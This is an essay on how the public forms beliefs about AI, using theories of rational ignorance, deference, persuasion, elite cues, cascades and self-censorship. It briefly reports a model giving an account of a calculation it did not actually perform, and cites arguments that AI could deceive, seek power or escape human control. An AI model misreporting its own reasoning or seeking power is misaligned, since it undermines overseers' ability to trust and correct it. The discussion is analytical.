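# Public understanding of AI, and whether complexity leads people to accept prevailing narratives

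## The claim and what would test it

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people outside the field know about the technology, what they believe about its benefits and dangers, and how they come to believe it. Few of them can test for themselves whether a chatbot can reason or whether a future system could escape human control, so they rely on journalists, scientists, company heads, politicians or friends. Much of what they believe about AI therefore rests on deference, which means believing a claim because a person or institution makes it, without checking the reasons. The alternative is scrutiny, which means weighing the reasons for a claim or checking the reliability of whoever makes it.

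A common explanation of public attitudes is that the complexity of AI leads people to accept whatever account of it prevails. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), a paper on how people judge AI's reasoning, includes a version of this explanation. It says that media narratives shape attitudes and leave the public with a broad but often superficial understanding, and that people who lack information fall back on stereotypes. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes a related argument, that limited awareness of AI leads to misconceptions, which in turn make public debate poorer. Both papers present these claims as background from earlier work. The explanation could apply to both reassuring and alarming beliefs, since a person who thinks AI is harmless and a person who expects it to kill everyone may have picked up their views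 in the same way.

### Why AI is hard to judge from outside

The difficulty begins with how developers make these systems. An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote it to do. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Customers can tip the driver because somebody coded that option. Nobody writes a language model this way. Developers choose a general design and a large body of text, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the next word well. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but doesn't control the exact shape. The training target is also only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that predicting the next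 word overlaps only partly with giving accurate, helpful answers.

As a result, the makers cannot fully explain what their own products do. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares the units inside a model to letters of the alphabet, which mean little until they combine, except that nobody knows how these letters fit together. Researchers have made some progress. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million recognisable concepts in one medium-sized model, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 experts, still concluded in February 2026 that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told Fortune (2025) about a case in which a model's answer described a calculation,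 but the team's tools found no evidence that the model had performed it.

Some experts think this matters less, because people cannot see into one another's minds either and still depend on one another every day, as Fortune also reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, warns in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its inner workings. People judge most technologies by whether they work reliably under real conditions. This seems right, but judging AI this way depends entirely on evidence about performance, and companies hold much of that evidence.

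Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security, and they also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can try. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what the developers of large AI models disclose, puts the average at 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the researchers changed their criteria in 2025, which may account for some of that fall. The new criteria do not so easily explain the drop in cooperation. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a transparency report in 2025, compared with 74% in 2024. Some companies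 went against the trend, including IBM and the smaller company Writer, which both raised their scores significantly.

A further problem is that the largest risks concern systems nobody has built yet. Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks that already cause documented harm from others that are more uncertain but could be severe. Existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, is among the uncertain ones, and no accident record can establish how large it is. Much of the argument about it is theoretical. Amodei wrote in 2025 that some people find the argument that AI could become deceitful and seek power thoroughly compelling, while others find it laughably unconvincing, and that he could sympathise with both.

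A diligent member of the public could read everything published about AI and still have to decide whose judgement to trust. Some deference is unavoidable, as it is in medicine, so the fact that people defer is not by itself evidence that complexity has made them credulous. It matters more whom they defer to and whether they check that person or institution in any way.

### Five default narratives

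A default narrative is the account of a subject that people meet most often and repeat when they have not examined it. Five candidates for AI, each with someone who argues for it or for something close to it:

- *AI is only a tool.* The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li takes this line in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI is a tool, and its values are human values* (2024); the reasoning is in the title, since a tool has no values beyond those of the people who make and use it.
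- *Its advance cannot be stopped.* "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," Amodei wrote in 2025, on the ground that the forces driving AI are too powerful, rivalry between the United States and China among them.
- *Our country must win the race.* Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argues in Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026) that American technology has to win at every level, because exports bring in tax revenue and tax revenue pays for defence.
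- *New technology always creates new jobs.* Huang makes the case for AI in particular: it needs new chip plants, computer plants and data centres, and people have to build them.
- *AI is likely to destroy humanity.* Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: training gives a system goals that nobody chose, and a system far more capable than people would have no reason to keep them alive while it pursued those goals.

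Any of these views may be right, though they can hardly all be right. How a person formed a belief does not settle whether it is true, and someone can hold a correct view of AI simply because they have heard it often. The subject here is how people come to hold such views.

The slogans are also cruder than the positions behind them. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor argue for treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and expect profound effects. They are relatively calm because they think benefits and harms arise when people use a system, which leaves many points at which to intervene. Huang's remark about jobs covers construction and manufacturing over the next few years, so it is much narrower than the slogan's "always". People also mean different things by the race. Amodei wants export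 controls on chips so that democracies stay ahead of China. Huang, whose company sells the chips, thinks every country should have AI and worries most that "science fiction" will scare Americans out of using it.

Both men have a commercial interest in what people believe. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), Huang himself suggests that some companies hope for regulations that favour them. A listener who considers such interests, including Huang's, is already scrutinising what they are told, even if they cannot explain what a chip does.

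It is unclear which of these accounts prevails. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a worldview centred on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, dominated the discussion, and they offered their own as the alternative. Ordinary people's descriptions of AI look different. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" with their own metaphor, and collected almost 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of these into 20 common types, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. Overall, the metaphors presented AI as warm and competent, and they became warmer and more human-like over the period.

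That evidence is hard to reconcile with a public that simply repeats one story, whether frightening or soothing, but it has limits. The participants were users of a paid survey site, though the researchers found that they matched the population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. The question was about how AI works, so people with strong fears about its future had no particular reason to mention them. A metaphor also does not show how long the person who offers it has thought about it.

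### From ignorance to acceptance in four steps

Researchers who study science communication have argued for decades about a similar explanation, the deficit model, which holds that people disagree with experts because they lack facts, so more facts should change their minds. The name came from social scientists who thought the idea naive, as Nerlich (2013) recounts. Brian Wynne criticised the model in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), drawing on interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Government scientists first expected no effects. The government then announced a three-week ban on sheep sales, which it later extended indefinitely. The scientists had relied on observations of clay soils, which lock caesium in, while the acid peat of the hills let it pass back into the grass.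 They also penned sheep in for an experiment after farmers had warned that penned hill sheep lose condition, and later quietly abandoned it for that reason. The farmers lost faith in the scientists because of this conduct, and teaching them chemistry would not have restored it. Wynne concluded that people's responses to expert advice depend on their trust in institutions and, beneath that, on their social ties and sense of who they are. However, the statistical analysis in *Science in Society* (2004) points to knowledge as a clear influence on attitudes to science, though in a less simple way than the deficit model implies.

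What the deficit model was meant to explain, as Wynne (2008) puts it, was public dissent. The claim about AI starts from the same ignorance and arrives at the opposite result, acceptance. Ignorance on its own can hardly account for both, so the claim needs further steps. There are four in all:

1. People know little about AI.
2. Finding it complex makes them defer or look away.
3. They defer to the prevailing account.
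4. They do so without scrutiny.

The explanation depends on all of them. For example, people might be ignorant and deferential but defer to such different sources that no single account gains support.

Low scores on tests of what AI is, where people encounter it and how it works would support step 1, and high scores would count against it. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for these tests because people can be wrong about how much they understand. Which facts a test covers also matters. Someone may not notice the AI in an email filter but still know that experts disagree about extinction risk from AI, and knowing about that disagreement is probably more useful for forming opinions about risk.

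Step 2 is a causal claim, so a correlation can't establish it. People with no interest in a subject tend to know less about it and may also be content to leave it to others, even if complexity causes neither. Better evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign people to a simpler or a more complex version of the same subject. The step would gain support if the group with the complex version trusted authorities more or chose to read less. It would count against the step if complexity made no difference, or made people curious or suspicious. Suspicion is plausible, since *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* states that a lack of transparency reduces trust in AI. Choosing to read less would also be ambiguous evidence, because someone who practises information avoidance, which is choosing not to learn something that is freely available, may end up with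 no opinion about AI rather than accepting the prevailing one.

To test step 3, researchers have to identify the prevailing account without looking at what the public believes. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because any majority opinion could be called the default narrative after the fact. They could count news stories, or statements by prominent people, and compare the result with polls. The step would gain support if majority opinion matched the most frequent account and shifted after that account did. The order matters because editors also follow their readers. It would count heavily against the step if most people believed the opposite of what they heard most often. It would also count heavily against the step if each group followed its own leaders, because people would then be deferring without any one account prevailing.

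The last step is perhaps the hardest to establish, though it is the easiest to assume. Evidence for it would be that weak arguments about AI persuade people as well as strong ones, or that a speaker's record and interests don't affect how much people believe the speaker. The opposite findings would count against it. People can judge arguments and sources in these ways without technical training. Wynne listed the standards laypeople use to judge experts: whether their predictions come true, whether they take account of what others know, whether they admit mistakes, whom they work for and how honest they have been in the past. Anyone can apply these standards to an AI company or its critics. The farmers, however, could check the scientists' claims against a lifetime's knowledge of sheep and soil, and most people have nothing comparable for AI.

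Silence is weak evidence of acceptance. One farmer told Wynne's team, "We can't argue with them, but you can think your own ideas." Many of the farmers suspected that the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant was a source of the contamination. They kept their doubts from journalists, partly because they had relatives and neighbours who worked there. Wynne thought an attitude survey could easily have recorded them as "don't knows".

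## Why a complex subject makes people rely on others

Someone who finds AI hard to understand can study it, ignore it, guess, or take another person's word. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and political scientists have tried to explain which of these people do, and why. Most of them wrote before chatbots existed and about other subjects, such as elections and everyday devices, so applying their theories to AI extends the original work.

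### The cost of finding out

The economist Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, explained ignorance without assuming that people are lazy or stupid. His voters want whichever government benefits them most, but they also value their time, so they gather information only while the next piece is worth more than the time it takes to find and absorb. In an election it is worth very little, because one vote almost never decides the result and choosing well therefore rarely benefits the voter.

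A sum shows how little is at stake. Call p the probability that one vote decides the election, and B the benefit to the voter if the better party wins. Voting for the better party is then worth p × B. Take a chance of 1 in 10 million and a generous benefit of $50,000:

1/10,000,000 × $50,000 = $0.005

That is half a cent, and the return on studying is even smaller, because study only improves the chance of picking the better party. If many hours of reading raised that chance from 50% to 75%, the voter would earn about an eighth of a cent. Downs concluded that political ignorance is "a highly rational response to the facts of political life", an idea now known as rational ignorance. Everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate, including citizens who did none of the reading, so each has a reason to leave it to others.

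Nobody can avoid learning something, though. Downs describes "free" information that reaches people without any special effort, through small talk, the car radio or a newspaper at the barber's. Persuaders add to it, and they can do so without lying by choosing true facts that all favour one side. Those with more money can reach more people. If this is right, most people's picture of AI consists of whatever they came across while doing something else, and companies and campaign groups have shaped a good part of it.

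Complexity plays a small part in this theory. Even an easy subject isn't worth studying when the return is half a cent, so Downs's argument would explain public ignorance of AI policy just as well if AI were simple. It also implies that people will learn what benefits them directly. An accountant gains from knowing how often a chatbot gets tax rules wrong, but has no comparable reason to study how governments should license the most powerful models. Downs made exceptions for people who enjoy being informed, people who expect a very close election, people who want to sway other voters, and lobbyists.

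Existential risk barely increases a selfish voter's incentive to become informed. Suppose the voter values their own life at $10 million, and the better party would cut their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The benefit is $100,000, but a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election reduces it to one cent. Caring about other people makes far more difference. A benefit of $100 to each of 300 million citizens totals $30 billion, and the same chance of bringing that about is worth $3,000 to a voter who values everyone's benefit as much as their own. That would justify a good deal of reading. Downs's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his assumption that voters are selfish.

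In The Hastings Center's *Motivated Ignorance*, the philosopher Daniel Williams points to a different weakness in Downs's account. Many people follow politics closely and have far more information than they need, yet still hold confident false beliefs. The effort of learning can't explain that. Williams suggests that they are avoiding the consequences of being informed, which include anxiety about a dark future and the loss of standing in a group that holds the belief. A defender of Downs could answer that Downs made an exception for people who read about politics for pleasure. They have little reason to check whether what they read is true, since a misinformed vote does them no more harm than an ignorant one. This seems a fair reply, but it means that someone who reads a lot about AI may not be scrutinising any of it.

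Voters might also manage with shortcuts. Downs thought party ideologies were one such shortcut, because a voter who knows roughly what a party stands for does not need to compare every policy. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, a defence of rational ignorance, argues that shortcuts do not make up for missing knowledge and sometimes make matters worse. On AI, a party label is a poor guide as long as the parties keep changing their positions.

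### When deferring is the rational choice

Downs's citizens stay ignorant because learning the truth isn't worth their time. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) considers people who do care about the truth and concludes that they too should often take someone else's word for it. He starts with beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine checking any one of these beliefs, but not all of them.

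Hardwig considers a layperson who has no evidence for a claim and an expert who does. He argues that if the layperson has good reasons to think the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry, the layperson also has good reasons to believe the claim. These reasons are unusual because they don't help establish the claim itself. The case that smoking causes cancer does not get stronger when one more person hears that doctors have studied it. The layperson has evidence about the expert, and the chain of trust has to end with someone who has evidence for the claim itself.

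Hardwig argues that refusing to defer would leave people worse off, because someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layperson can raise an objection, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one, so the layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems sound. Deferring still makes sense if the layperson chooses the wrong expert, since a lesser expert's opinion will usually be better than an untrained guess.

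Scientists depend on others in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article came about. AI researchers are in a similar position whenever they cite somebody else's test of a model.

Hardwig was describing what a rational person should do, so his argument predicts behaviour only to the extent that people are rational. If they are, they will defer to those who have studied AI longest, but with reservations. Hardwig says laypeople may refuse to defer if they suspect that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, won't admit a mistake, is protecting colleagues or has given in to pressure from the field. He thinks these suspicions matter more for laypeople than for fellow experts, who can test the argument itself.

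Hardwig's case for relying on experts is less helpful on existential risk. He grants that when the best experts disagree, a layperson has no rational way to choose between them and must either suspend belief or admit to deciding on some other basis. He also assumes that sustained inquiry helps to settle the question. Long study plainly helps a cardiologist read a heart trace, but it is much less clear that it helps anyone forecast human extinction. People who followed Hardwig's reasoning would probably answer "don't know" to many poll questions about AI.

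Critics have complained that this kind of trust is blind, because a layperson would need to know what experts know to tell whether someone is an expert. Hardwig partly concedes this, since he thinks a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks. He suggests consulting other experts, as a patient asks several doctors about a heart specialist, though he admits that this extends people's dependence on experts and doesn't end it. Judging experts by their record, as the sheep farmers Wynne studied did, is a better answer, but it works for a company's claims about next year's product and not for claims about the distant future.

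### Arguments, cues and obscurity

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the early 1980s, and it is psychology's best-known account of whether people weigh arguments or only look at who is making them. "Elaboration" is the amount of thought a person gives to the arguments in a message. As Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* explains, people who think hard take a central route and respond to the arguments. Others take a peripheral route and respond to simple cues, such as how likeable the speaker is or how many arguments there are, whatever their quality. The central route requires both motivation and ability.

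Downs's theory is about motivation, while complexity affects whether readers meet the requirement of ability. A reader may care a great deal about AI and still be unable to follow an argument about how training shapes a model's goals. That reader has little to judge the argument by except the author's job title, the length of the text and how confident it sounds.

In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told university students about a proposal to require everyone to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students heard that it might start the next year, and others that it was ten years off. The researchers gave them either strong or weak arguments for the proposal, and attributed the arguments either to a national commission on higher education or to a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the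 arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source.

AI risk resembles the exam that is ten years off, except that the arguments are harder. On this model, most people should find a weak argument about extinction nearly as convincing as a strong one if a professor makes it. The quality of an argument should matter more when the language is plain and the subject is the reader's own job. The model does not imply that any particular account will win, since alarming and reassuring accounts can both come with impressive credentials, and people can reject a claim because they dislike the speaker. Petty and Cacioppo also expected opinions formed through cues to be less durable. If they are right, people who accepted a default narrative because of who told it should change their minds fairly easily.

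Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that persuasion has one route rather than two. They say a person who thinks "she is an expert, and experts are usually right" is reasoning from evidence just as much as someone who works through the details. Earlier experimenters had tended to give people short, simple facts about the speaker and long, complicated arguments, so what looked like two kinds of persuasion may have been a difference between easy and hard material. Defenders of the original model reply that it already lets a speaker's expertise work as a cue or as an argument, and that the routes differ in how much people think. Trusting a researcher's credentials might be the carelessness that Petty and Cacioppo describe or the sensible deference that Hardwig recommends, and a survey answer looks the same in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to give people a good reason to doubt the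 researcher and see whether they change their minds.

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber observes in *The Guru Effect* that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". When a passage makes no sense, it may simply be muddled, but readers who respect the author find it more natural to assume that it contains something worth finding. The harder that is to find, the deeper the passage seems. Admirers also encourage one another, so admiration can grow out of control across a whole population. This resembles an information cascade, in which one person after another copies earlier choices and ignores their own evidence.

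The guru effect could help people on every side of the AI debate, whether a company founder making cryptic remarks about superintelligence or someone offering a dense mathematical argument that humanity is doomed. However, Sperber, who described the effect, also argues with Clément and other colleagues in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. The two ideas are compatible if obscurity impresses only those who already trust the speaker. The same passage would more likely arouse suspicion if it came from a stranger or a company people dislike. The guru effect would then strengthen existing loyalties without making the public as a whole more credulous.

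### Taking cues from leaders

In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller set out a theory about elite cues, which are signals from politicians, experts or other prominent people about what to think on an issue. Loyalty is central to the theory, which Zaller called the Receive-Accept-Sample model after its three stages.

People must receive a message before they can accept or resist it. According to an axiom from the book, reproduced in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the more someone engages with an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it. People tend to resist messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. For example, a loyal Republican who doesn't know which party supports an AI bill can't reject it out of party loyalty.

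In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people form an opinion when a pollster asks for it, rather than reporting one they already have. People hold a mix of considerations, many of them contradictory, and answer by averaging the ones that come to mind, which tend to be recent. Someone who has just read about AI detecting tumours may tell a pollster that AI does more good than harm, then say the opposite a month later after reading about layoffs. This would explain why people's answers change over time and why trivial changes in wording affect them.

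A message changes someone's mind only if they receive it and then accept it, so the chance of persuasion is the chance of receiving the message multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. Suppose a party launches a campaign about AI that reaches out to three people who lean towards the other party. The least attentive has a 20% chance of receiving the message and a 90% chance of accepting it. For the moderately attentive person, both figures are 60%. The most attentive has a 90% chance of receiving it and a 20% chance of accepting it. Their chances of being persuaded are 18%, 36% and 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show how people who know a little can be easier to persuade than people who know nothing.

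The overall effect depends on whether leaders agree. If they all say much the same about AI, nobody has a partisan reason to resist, and people who pay more attention should be more likely to accept the message. If leaders divide, opinion should split along party lines, especially among the people who follow the issue most closely. *The RAS Model* tests this second prediction. Neither pattern fits the common explanation very well, because in Zaller's model the least informed people are unlikely to adopt the prevailing account, much of which never reaches them.

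Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, raises the most damaging objections himself. He cites research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when choosing whom to vote for. A majority opinion on AI in a poll could have just as little effect on votes. Leaders also respond to what they think the public wants. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, and he acted on that belief, although polls did not show that voters felt so strongly. When leaders say what they expect the public to want, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the public followed.

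Zaller still thinks the core of the model works for the positions people state in surveys. Part of his evidence comes from a 2008 survey of registered American voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 73% of those who did not back higher taxes on the rich favored limiting abortion, compared with 16% of those who backed them. A view on tax doesn't seem to imply a view on abortion, and Zaller suspects people picked up both from the same leaders. He admits they might have reached both by reasoning from their own values, and a single survey can't rule that out.

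In his 1992 book, Zaller gave the main role in leading public opinion to science-minded elites, who worked out good policies that the parties then spread. He now thinks that interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians matter more. If that holds for AI, the messages that reach the public through party leaders may have little to do with what most AI researchers believe.

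### Feeling that one already understands

People who think they understand a subject have no obvious need to rely on others. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people easily believe they understand how something works, until they are asked to explain it. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and read an expert's account. They also re-rated their understanding. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of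 Explanatory Depth*, which uses the same kind of task, measures the illusion as the drop in people's ratings from before they write an explanation to straight after.

The ratings fell. A later calculation from two of the original studies put the effect size d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, at 0.49. If that spread was about 1.5 points, the ratings dropped by roughly three quarters of a point. People were better judges of what they knew about national capitals, film plots and how to cook pasta. An explanation of a mechanism has many layers, and people seem to mistake understanding the top layer for understanding the rest.

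They may also confuse using a device with understanding it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of somebody connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Chatbots can cause the same confusion, perhaps more than most devices, because people need hardly any instructions to use them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may count as their own knowledge whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. So this illusion of understanding should be common among regular users of AI and make them less inclined to ask an expert.

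The illusion of understanding is a problem for any theory in which complexity leads to deference. Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay, for instance, proposed that people who feel they don't understand an issue come to feel dependent on the government, which leads them to trust it. This process wouldn't start in someone who believes they already understand the issue. They might still repeat the default narrative, but they would think they knew it was true.

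The ratings may fall for reasons other than people discovering a gap in their knowledge of the thing they tried to explain. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report three experiments in which explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. If failing to explain a zipper makes people more modest about unrelated things too, the drop doesn't only reflect what they learned about their knowledge of zippers. People may also first take the question to be about using the object and later take it to be about the mechanism, in which case they never held a false belief about the mechanism. This second objection seems weaker, because the same confusion can occur outside the laboratory. People who say they understand AI may only mean that they can use it, and anyone who then relies on that feeling to judge a claim about how AI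 works is making the mistake that Rozenblit and Keil described.

The cause is also in dispute. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found a larger illusion for topics that people feel they ought to understand. But in their 2024 experiment, in which 255 Colombian students rated how well they understood events in their country's history, neither the social value of the knowledge nor an extra memory task directly affected the illusion. It is therefore unclear whether growing pressure to seem knowledgeable about AI will make the illusion worse.

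Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, thinks that scientists' own understanding may also be patchy, and that science succeeds because they learn to draw on what other people understand. This partly reconciles his account with the other theories, since the same person can be overconfident and still depend on others. It remains unclear how often people notice this dependence and choose carefully whom to depend on.

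### Where the predictions conflict

The theories are partly compatible, since the same person might follow a political party on AI policy, trust a doctor on medical AI and rely on their own impression of a chatbot. In some situations, however, the theories lead to opposite predictions.

| Situation | One prediction | A conflicting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pays little attention to AI | They accept the prevailing account (the common explanation) | Much of that account never reaches them (Zaller) |
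| Experts disagree about a risk | People suspend judgement (Hardwig) | People side with leaders they already trust (Zaller) |
| A hard argument about AI becomes easy to follow | Readers respond more to its quality (Petty and Cacioppo) | Readers should still leave the verdict to experts (Hardwig) |
| Good information about AI becomes free and effortless | People take it in (Downs) | People still avoid what they would rather not know (Williams, for The Hastings Center) |
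| Someone uses a chatbot daily without knowing how it works | They defer to people who do know (Hardwig) | They trust their own judgement (Rozenblit and Keil) |

The conflict over daily users matters most for the claim about complexity, and an experiment could address it. Researchers could ask one group to explain how a chatbot produces an answer, then compare that group's trust in AI experts with the trust of a group that wasn't asked. If failing to explain it increased people's trust, that would suggest a false sense of understanding had made them less willing to defer. In that case, people defer when a subject feels complex to them, and its actual complexity matters only if they notice it.

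## How a consensus forms, and when it is evidence

Someone who relies on others still has to decide whom to believe, and many people accept the view that most people, or most experts, hold because it seems safer. Whether it is safer depends on how those people came to agree.

### How a crowd can agree on very little evidence

An information cascade can form even when no one is foolish or afraid. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that is right more often than not, and sees what earlier people chose but not why.

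Suppose people decide in turn whether a new chatbot is reliable enough for medical questions, and that both answers are equally likely at the start. Each person tries the chatbot briefly and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own impression.

The first person has only their own impression to go on. The second can infer that impression from the first person's choice, but still follows their own, because the evidence is balanced if the two conflict. Suppose the first two both chose "reliable" and the third person's impression is bad. The third now has two good impressions against one bad one, so they sensibly choose "reliable" as well. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have chosen "reliable" whatever their own impression was. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third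 and also chooses "reliable", as does everyone afterwards.

If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one choice is two ahead. From a level start, the chance that the next two people are both right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise the count is level again and the process repeats. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is:

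0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5%

It takes three or four people, on average, to start a cascade. The chance that the cascade is wrong is 15.5%, even if a million more people join it. If 101 people instead judged independently and took a vote, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. In the original version of the model, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, so some of them start copying sooner and more cascades go wrong, about a quarter of them.

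Private impressions of long-term AI risk are probably much less accurate than 70%. At 55%, the same formula makes 40% of cascades wrong.

Cascades are also fragile. Everyone can work out that the agreement rests on a lead of two, however many people have joined since. If someone publishes contrary evidence as strong as one private impression, the lead drops to one, and the next person with doubts will act on them. Bikhchandani and colleagues think this is why fashions and mass behaviour can change so abruptly. If belief in a default narrative about AI is a cascade, one credible test result could undo it. A belief that survives a lot of contrary evidence must have some other support, such as party loyalty.

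In the model, a mistaken consensus can last because people see each other's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. If they could also see the evidence, it would keep accumulating, and a long enough run of contrary evidence would correct the mistake. In public discussion of AI, a published safety test gives readers some evidence to weigh, while a headline about how many scientists are worried gives them only a conclusion.

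### When another expert's agreement counts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman reached a similar conclusion about experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing from a hundred followers tells a listener no more than hearing from the guru. The same can be true without blind loyalty. If expert X makes a claim and expert Y agrees, Y's agreement adds evidence only when:

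P(Y agrees, given that X is right) > P(Y agrees, given that X is wrong)

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely, and X, who is right 70% of the time, endorses it. The listener should now think it 70% likely. If Y is equally reliable and fully independent, Y's agreement raises the probability to 84%. If Y always repeats X's opinions, it stays at 70%. If Y examines X's reasons first, and would endorse 90% of X's correct claims but only 60% of the mistaken ones, Y's agreement raises it to 78%. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that it is independent, and a colleague who checks before agreeing is partly independent.

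Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and gives a qualified defence of treating the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it. One reason is that people may choose their gurus well. If followers tend to leave a guru who makes mistakes, a large following is some evidence that the guru is reliable, even if no follower can check any of the guru's claims.

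Goldman thinks two people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. AI researchers may agree because they studied in the same few laboratories and read the same papers. Agreement between people with different training and employers should be stronger evidence.

### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Visible agreement can also mislead because some people say nothing. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster and political scientist, proposed a theory of this in the 1970s called the spiral of silence. She argued that people fear isolation and constantly gauge which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look rarer than it is, so more of the people who share it keep quiet too. To measure this, she asked survey respondents whether, on a long train journey, they would want to discuss an opinion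 voiced by a stranger.

The effect seems to be real but small. Jörg Matthes and colleagues (2018) pooled 66 studies and found a correlation of about 0.1 between how much support people saw for their opinion and how willing they were to express it. The correlation was stronger when people talked with family, friends or neighbours, which fits the case of the Cumbrian farmers who kept quiet about their suspicions of Sellafield. An employee of a firm that has staked its future on AI might hide doubts about whether the product works, and someone whose friends all expect catastrophe might hide doubts that it will happen.

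A related problem is pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group misjudge what the others think. In the best-known case, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) studied drinking at Princeton University. In one of their studies, which *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs, 132 students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they and the average student were with campus drinking habits. They rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of students in general. Each had apparently assumed that the others' behaviour reflected their real views, while knowing their own misgivings. Such a mistaken belief can also become true over time. By December, according to *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022), the men's private attitudes had moved towards the norm they had imagined.

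AI researchers may misread one another in the same way. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, mentions colleagues who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, yet seem to live as before. Anyone who saw only how they live would conclude that they expect nothing unusual. The paper also attributes academics' reluctance to speculate to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. Professors may therefore stay quiet more out of professional caution than because they are unworried.

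Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a stronger accusation in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Coxon wrote that senior people at AI companies tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. This is one person's account of conversations nobody else can check. Other researchers spoke up within days. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. The timing of these statements is consistent with worried people finding out they weren't alone, but also with a cascade.

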